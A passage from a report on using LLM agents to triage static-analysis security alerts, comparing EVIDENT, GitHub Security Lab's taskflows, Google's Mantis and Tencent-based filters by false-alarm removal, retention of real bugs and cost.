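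Another warning depended on a build setting. The source code contains a branch that looks reachable, but the kernel version under test has the branch's feature switched off. EVIDENT compiles the harness with the kernel's actual settings, so Eva could determine that the program never enters the branch. A model that reads the source has to find the setting and take it into account.

### What EVIDENT's perfect retention rate means

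EVIDENT kept all 40 bugs, but by Wilson's formula, that result is compatible with an underlying retention rate as low as 91%. The real uncertainty is larger because the bugs have limited variety. The automatic checks test for particular mistakes, so they don't prove that the harness allows everything the original driver can do. The researchers also developed these checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, though with a different model from the four in the evaluation. A test on new warnings would show whether other mistakes get through.

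The system leaves more than a third of the false alarms for people to review. The researchers examined the 58 that remained when it used GPT-5.5. In 22 cases, Eva had the necessary code but was not precise enough to rule out the error. In 21, the harness used simplified versions of functions that left out important limits, and in 9 it lacked a check made by the code that calls the driver. A better model might fix some of the harnesses, but the 22 cases where Eva was too imprecise require a better analyser.

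EVIDENT took about ten minutes per warning on average when it handled warnings one at a time, and the model cost about $0.50 per attempt. Codex, the general coding agent in the same comparison, cost $1.20 per warning. The engineering is probably the larger expense. EVIDENT has about 18,800 lines of code, including stand-ins for parts of the Linux kernel, and another kind of software would need its own stand-ins.

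### Running commands and misreading the result

An agent can also check a suspicion by running the program rather than reading the code. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt argued that this had not ended false positives. Dolan-Gavitt, who works for XBOW, a company that builds agents to find vulnerabilities, described an agent that ran a command successfully. The output came from the agent's own machine, but the model misread it as proof of a flaw.

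The talk therefore recommended that a model supply evidence and that software without AI decide whether that evidence is sufficient. EVIDENT follows the same principle but needs different evidence, because XBOW's agents try to show that a flaw exists, while EVIDENT tries to show that an error can't happen. Failing to trigger a flaw doesn't rule it out, which also limits what SWE-agent could have gained from its few attempts to write Java test programs.

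Dolan-Gavitt argued for independent checks with a calculation about rare events. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so only about 1% of the positive results are correct. If vulnerabilities are similarly rare in the code an agent searches, most of its reports will be false alarms even if it is very accurate.

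The argument is much weaker for triage, because a scanner has already narrowed the search. In Ghost Security's scans, about 90 of every 1,000 alerts were real. A filter that is right 99% of the time would keep 89 real alerts and about 9 false ones, so roughly nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be real. At 90% accuracy, it would keep 81 real alerts and 91 false ones, so fewer than half would be real. Spot checks would be unlikely to find the 9 real alerts it dismissed, because they would be mixed in with 819 false alarms.

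Dolan-Gavitt said that models "cannot (yet)" validate their own findings and that this might change, which it partly has. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review with co-authors from NIST, finds that by October 2025 agents had discovered, validated and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Within months, open-weight models could also discover and validate vulnerabilities without human help.

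That progress is weaker evidence about whether agents dismiss alarms correctly. Lbath and colleagues measure correctness as the share of delivered results that hold up, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system has missed in real software. An agent could score well on this measure and still reject many real flaws. Wrong dismissals were still common in at least one difficult setting, the kernel comparison, which used a model from April 2026.

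### Who should make the final decision

Leaving the decision to the model covers the most alerts, because it can judge any alert, including one that depends on who runs a script or what the company considers secret. But the losses range from about 1% for SWE-agent on injection flaws in the OWASP Benchmark to 45% for Codex on the kernel bugs. A team would need to measure the loss on its own kinds of alert before letting a model suppress any.

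The evidence for using a second model call to check the first is mixed. It helped one model when the task was to compare a specific claim with specific lines of code, but reviews of a whole verdict discarded valid findings or repeated the first error. For triage, this suggests having the model name the protection that makes an alert harmless, then using a separate call to check that the protection exists and covers every path. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on scanner alerts.

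A program should decide wherever it can check the error precisely. BugLens had a higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 (76.5% vs. 71%) because it removed 25 more false alarms, but it also dismissed 14 real bugs that EVIDENT kept. Reviewers who chose BugLens over EVIDENT would therefore avoid fewer than two extra false alarms for every real bug they lost, which is a bad trade-off for most kernel developers.

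Many alerts can't be checked this way. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) points out that some questions about programs, such as whether an outside library is safe to use, are too hard to turn into a formal test or depend on evidence that no one can express formally. EVIDENT assumes that an attacker controls the flagged input and doesn't test whether an attack would succeed. Many false alarms depend on where the code runs or whom the project trusts, as in Sajadi and colleagues' sample. A program could settle those only if someone first wrote down the project's rules about trust. Until then, a model can collect the relevant facts, but a person has to approve dismissing the alert if missing a real vulnerability would do serious harm.

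## Reports from teams that use such agents, and the cost

GitHub and Google have described how they use agents to check security findings in their own work, and a research team has tested several filters on alarms from Tencent's code reviews. Only the Tencent study reports how many false alarms and how many real bugs the filters removed. The GitHub and Google accounts are still useful for showing how teams divide the work between models, ordinary programs and people.

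### How GitHub triages CodeQL alerts

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, regularly runs CodeQL on selected projects. *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* describes how the team used language models, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5, to triage the alerts. The models could fetch and search files, but they could not run the code or call another analysis tool.

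The Lab does not leave the plan to the model. It breaks the work into a "taskflow", a fixed series of small tasks, because the models skipped steps when they received one long assignment. An alert goes through five stages:

1. The model collects facts about the alert and cites the file and line for each.
2. It compares these facts with common causes of false alarms and drops the alert if one applies.
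3. It writes a report on each remaining alert from its notes, without analysing the code further.
4. It checks the report and drops the alert if information is missing or inconsistent.
5. The software opens an entry in GitHub's issue tracker, and a researcher reviews it.

Most of the alerts concerned GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. CodeQL warns if an outsider's text or code might run inside a workflow. The Lab's researchers knew from experience why such alerts are often harmless:

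- The event that starts the workflow gives it no special privileges.
- The project's maintainers have switched the workflow off.
- The workflow has few permissions and uses no passwords or other secrets.
- The input can't carry an attack (a pull request's number, for example), or the workflow never runs the outsider's code.
- Other workflows can call the flagged one, but none that runs with privileges does.

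The Lab also triaged some alerts about cross-site scripting in JavaScript. The false alarms often came from a project's own sanitization function or from input that no attacker could realistically control. The Lab prompted the model to list what makes an attack possible and what prevents it, so that a person could decide.

At first the model read the workflow files itself to find which events start a workflow. It sometimes recorded only some of the events, or gave contradictory answers about whether the workflow had privileges. The Lab then wrote ordinary programs for these lookups and let the model call them, which made the results much more consistent. EVIDENT similarly leaves the final check on kernel warnings to a static analyser.

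The Lab found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way. GitHub says the method greatly reduces false positives, but does not say how many alerts the model judged or dismissed, so readers cannot calculate a removal rate, a retention rate or the yield per alert. No one triaged the same alerts by hand or with a single prompt for comparison. The Lab also picked CodeQL rules for which it could write clear instructions, so the method would probably do worse on a scanner's full output.

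In its fourth stage, the Lab's taskflow drops an alert when a step fails, whereas EVIDENT and QASecClaw keep it. Dropping it is reasonable for researchers who search other people's projects for flaws worth reporting, since a wrongly dropped alert means they miss one discovery. A company that filters alerts on its own code should keep the alert, because wrongly dropping it would leave a vulnerability in that code.

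The taskflows can also reuse what reviewers have learned. If a researcher dismisses an alert because of a project's custom permission check, the model can read that reason when it reviews later alerts from the same project. This gives it information about trust that the flagged code may not contain. But models often accept reassuring claims unchecked, and a recorded reason is one of these claims. A separate call to verify each claim would be a sensible addition. In *Trusting the Tool*, such a call recovered 12 points of detection for one model.

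### Audits that suggest flaws and then test them

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes how the Lab later dropped the scanner and had a model propose the alerts. The model first divides a repository into components and records what each is for, where untrusted input enters and what an ordinary user may do. It then suggests kinds of vulnerability each component might have, under instructions not to investigate them yet.

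A second task starts with a fresh context and audits every suggestion. Its prompt describes the suggestions as unverified and finding nothing as acceptable. To accept a suggestion, the model must cite files and lines and describe a realistic attack that gives someone privileges the component is not meant to grant. The audit thus triages these suggestions in place of a scanner's alerts.

Recording each component's purpose helps the model rule out attacks that would gain an attacker nothing, such as command injection in a tool that exists to run its user's scripts. The model handled most kinds of application well but struggled with desktop programs, where it is often unclear whether to trust other software on the same computer.

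GitHub gives counts for 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users. The models were versions of GPT-5.

| Step | Issues |
|---|---:|
| The model suggested | 1,003 |
| The audit accepted | 139 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 91 |
| Researchers rejected as false | 20 |
| Researchers rejected as low severity | 52 |
| Researchers kept | 19 |

The audit's precision depends on what counts as a real vulnerability. Of the 91 issues that researchers examined, 71 (78%) described a flaw that existed, but only 19 (21%) were serious enough to report. Some of the others required a malicious administrator during installation. Low-severity issues made up 57% of what the audit let through, even though the prompt for the first task included an instruction to leave them out. GitHub nevertheless concludes that models are good at rejecting such issues.

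The model did not make up any of the 20 false results. Researchers could follow the evidence in every report, but in some cases the model had missed one of several login checks, and in others a browser protection blocked the attack. The repository has no evidence about the browser, so reading more files would not have helped in those cases.

The audit rejected 864 suggestions, and GitHub does not report rechecking them. If 2% of those were serious vulnerabilities, the audit discarded about 17, nearly as many as the researchers kept. GitHub advises running the process more than once because a second run can give entirely different results, so a single run can miss real flaws.

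Checking every rejection would take a lot of work. CyberArk's *Vulnhalla*, a security company's post about sorting CodeQL alerts, says it is hard to know how many alerts are real without spending years on review. Checking a random sample would take much less time. At ten minutes each, 100 rejected suggestions would take about 17 hours. If none were real, the share of real vulnerabilities among all the rejections would probably be below 4%, though about 30 of the 864 could still be real.

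In a later experiment, the Lab added a task to screen out low-severity results. The task removed about half of them, along with "a couple of borderline vulnerabilities" that the Lab had reported. If those were two of the 19 above, the task kept about 89% of the 19. The Lab decided it would rather read more low-severity reports than miss something important.

By the time of that post, the Lab had reported more than 80 vulnerabilities found through these audits. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, said in an interview that the team manually validates every report before sending it (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*). Each report demonstrates the flaw, and the researchers usually send it from their own accounts so that maintainers can ask questions. Stöckli believes this contributes to the team's "95% fix rate". Because people had already checked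 these reports, the rate reflects the whole process, including the review, and provides little evidence about the model's own verdicts.

Stöckli also told Zorz that older models needed more instructions for the same task, while newer ones can do worse when given too many. The team tests prompts against each other and deletes instructions that don't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain on SastBench with a prompt several pages long may therefore not carry over to current models.

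### Google's Mantis

Google released Mantis, an open-source agent framework for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, in September 2026. In *バグの発見と修正を支援するオープンソースの AI ハーネス、Mantis のスタートガイド*, a getting-started guide on Google's Japanese blog, Galloway and Zhang (2026) write that the company uses Mantis to do both "at machine speed". According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), Google built it because conventional AI code scanning produced many false positives and invented vulnerabilities. Mantis therefore tries to validate and reproduce a finding before it proposes a fix. A failed attempt doesn't rule out a flaw, so this approach is better suited to finding new vulnerabilities than to dismissing scanner alerts.

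Mantis is a set of skills, or packaged instructions, that a developer installs in a coding agent. The project's instructions recommend that beginners start in an interactive mode with a person involved. Google Cloud's longer-term aim is "immune" software that continuously finds, validates and patches its own weaknesses. It says that giving new agents the knowledge built up by earlier ones has improved efficiency and the success rate of fixes. That rate excludes any real vulnerabilities the agents dismissed.

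Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) report in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* that agents scan every code change Google deploys on its infrastructure. This shows that Google finds the method practical, but not how accurate it is. Google also has a commercial interest in showing that its AI and cloud services are secure.

### Filters tested on Tencent's alarms

Du and colleagues used their 433 labelled alarms from Tencent to compare plain prompts, prompts with worked examples, LLM4SA's enriched prompt and LLM4PFA, a system that Du and several co-authors had developed. In LLM4PFA, a program first collects the conditions along the path to the flagged operation. An LLM agent then gathers context to decide whether any run of the tested code could meet all of those conditions.

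The table shows two of the four models.

| Method | Claude Opus 4 removal | Claude Opus 4 retention | DeepSeek R1 removal | DeepSeek R1 retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain prompt | 26% | 83% | 29% | 84% |
| Prompt with examples | 72% | 74% | 65% | 83% |
| LLM4SA | 89% | 72% | 92% | 86% |
| LLM4PFA | 94% | 88% | 95% | 86% |

The plain prompt was hardly better than chance, with rates that add up to between 109% and 114% for all four models. LLM4PFA and LLM4SA's single enriched prompt both did far better. With DeepSeek R1, LLM4SA kept as many real bugs as LLM4PFA and removed only about ten fewer of the 328 false alarms. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA was clearly better, keeping about 17 more of the 105 real bugs. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt therefore came from selecting the right code, and the further gain from the agent depended on the model.

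LLM4PFA removed 98% of the false alarms with both GPT-4o and Qwen-3-Coder, but it kept only 75% of the real bugs with GPT-4o and 79% with Qwen-3-Coder. Du and colleagues say that companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. No setup did that while removing even half of the false alarms. They conclude that a model could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review, so a person would still review each alarm once.

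These alarms were probably easier than those a deployed filter would handle. Du and colleagues left out records with incomplete or unavailable code, including many false alarms. With those records, more than 90% of the alarms were false, versus 76% in the test set. Tencent's scanner also tends to flag problems that a reader can judge from a short piece of code. The alarms that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditions. An agent that chooses what to read might help most with such cases, but LLM4PFA failed on them too.

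### What a verdict costs

Xiong and Zhang recorded what the model providers charged for each alert. The averages range from $0.0028 for a single round to $0.1867 for about 20 rounds with a more expensive model. The longest investigations, at 27 rounds, cost only about $0.025 each because they used DeepSeek Chat, which is cheap.

| Underlying model | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
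| Claude Sonnet 4 | $0.0469 | $0.1867 | $0.1501 |
| DeepSeek Chat | $0.0028 | $0.0252 | $0.0215 |
| GPT-5 | $0.0311 | $0.0599 | $0.1052 |

The study gives no cost for the plain prompt, so the nearest baseline is Aider, which stops after one round. SWE-agent cost between three and eight times as much. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent removed about 106 more false alarms than Aider on the OWASP Benchmark, at an extra cost of roughly $1.27 per additional alarm. With DeepSeek Chat, it cost nearly eight times as much as Aider and removed almost exactly the same number.

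The methods tested on Tencent's alarms cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per alarm and took between 2 and 110 seconds. LLM4PFA with DeepSeek R1 took about a minute and cost $0.0025. Larger projects and newer models can cost far more. Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $1.20 for each kernel-driver warning. Repeated runs also raise the cost. Du and colleagues used the majority verdict of three runs. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) run the model several times to check that its verdicts are consistent. Three runs of SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 would cost about $0.45 per alert.

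Human review is much more expensive than an agent. Five Tencent developers and reviewers told Du and colleagues that a round of review takes about ten minutes on average. Tencent reviews an alarm a second time if the first reviewer considers it false, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes. Assuming a developer's time costs $60 an hour, one round costs $10. An agent that costs $0.15 per alert would then pay for itself by correctly removing two alerts in every 100, even if each removal saved only one round.

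Missing real vulnerabilities is a bigger problem than the price of running the agent. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, 90 of them real, one round of review takes about 167 hours without a filter. At its OWASP rates, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 would cut that to about 21 hours for $150, but it would also dismiss 20 of the real vulnerabilities (22.25%). The team would save about seven hours of work for each vulnerability it missed. A serious breach could easily cost more than that, so the choice between filters should depend mainly on the share of real vulnerabilities they keep, and very little on a price difference of ten cents per alert.

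A model can also save time without dismissing any alarms. Du and colleagues say that its written explanations cut the average review from about ten minutes to three, and that even partly wrong explanations help reviewers find the issue sooner. But reviewers who decide faster may also be checking less. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on an AI's answer. It also cites work in which explanations reduced this over-reliance because checking the answer was easier than solving the task alone.

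### Explaining alerts to developers instead

An agent can leave every alert on the list and help the developer judge each one. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, built SAFE, a code editor add-on that works this way. Before explaining an alert, its agent must look up the scanner's rule and read the flagged code and the two ends of the reported data path. It can search the rest of the project, but it may not change code or say whether the vulnerability is real.

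Twenty-four people tried this version and an earlier one that used a single prompt. They had 15 minutes with each to judge up to five alerts from a Java web application and propose fixes. The application's source code isn't public, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

| Measure | Single prompt | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct verdicts, average per person | 46% | 53% |
| Correct fixes for real vulnerabilities | 19% | 41% |
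| Average time per alert | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 |

Only the improvement in usability was statistically significant. The difference in fixes is large, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The interface changed along with the agent, and several participants said they preferred the new version for its shorter, better organised explanations. The experiment therefore can't show that reading more of the repository improved anything. The accuracy figures also combine real vulnerabilities and false alarms, so they don't give a removal or retention rate.

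The format of the explanations may work against triage. Every explanation must include an attack scenario and what an attacker would gain, even if the alert is false. In an earlier study of a prototype, Johnson and colleagues found that a fixed structure sometimes led the model to explain false alarms as if they were real. The new agent can discover that an alert is false, but its output has no field for a verdict. GitHub avoids this problem in its JavaScript prompts by requesting reasons for and against the alert being real.

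Trust in the assessment hardly changed between the two versions. In interviews, participants said links to the code helped them find and understand a problem, but they based their trust on reading the code themselves. Twenty of the 24 wanted the developer to make the final judgement.

Their results show that people often misjudge alerts too. The verdict counts treat "unsure" as wrong, but even without those answers, people were right only 56% of the time with the old version and 63% with the new one. Most were not experts. Fourteen had never used a SAST tool, and half had less than a year of Java experience. They took a median of 3.5 minutes per alert, while the annotator who labelled Xiong and Zhang's Java alerts took 25 minutes. If a company relies on human approval to catch an agent's mistakes, the reviewers need enough experience and time to disagree with the agent.

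Explanations also don't shorten the list of alerts. Reviewing 1,000 alerts at 3.5 minutes each would take 58 hours, while reviewing the 127 that SWE-agent would leave would take about 21 hours, even at ten minutes each. At a workshop that Johnson and colleagues held before the redesign, the participant with the most experience in secure programming said that people often lack the motivation even to start on a thousand findings.
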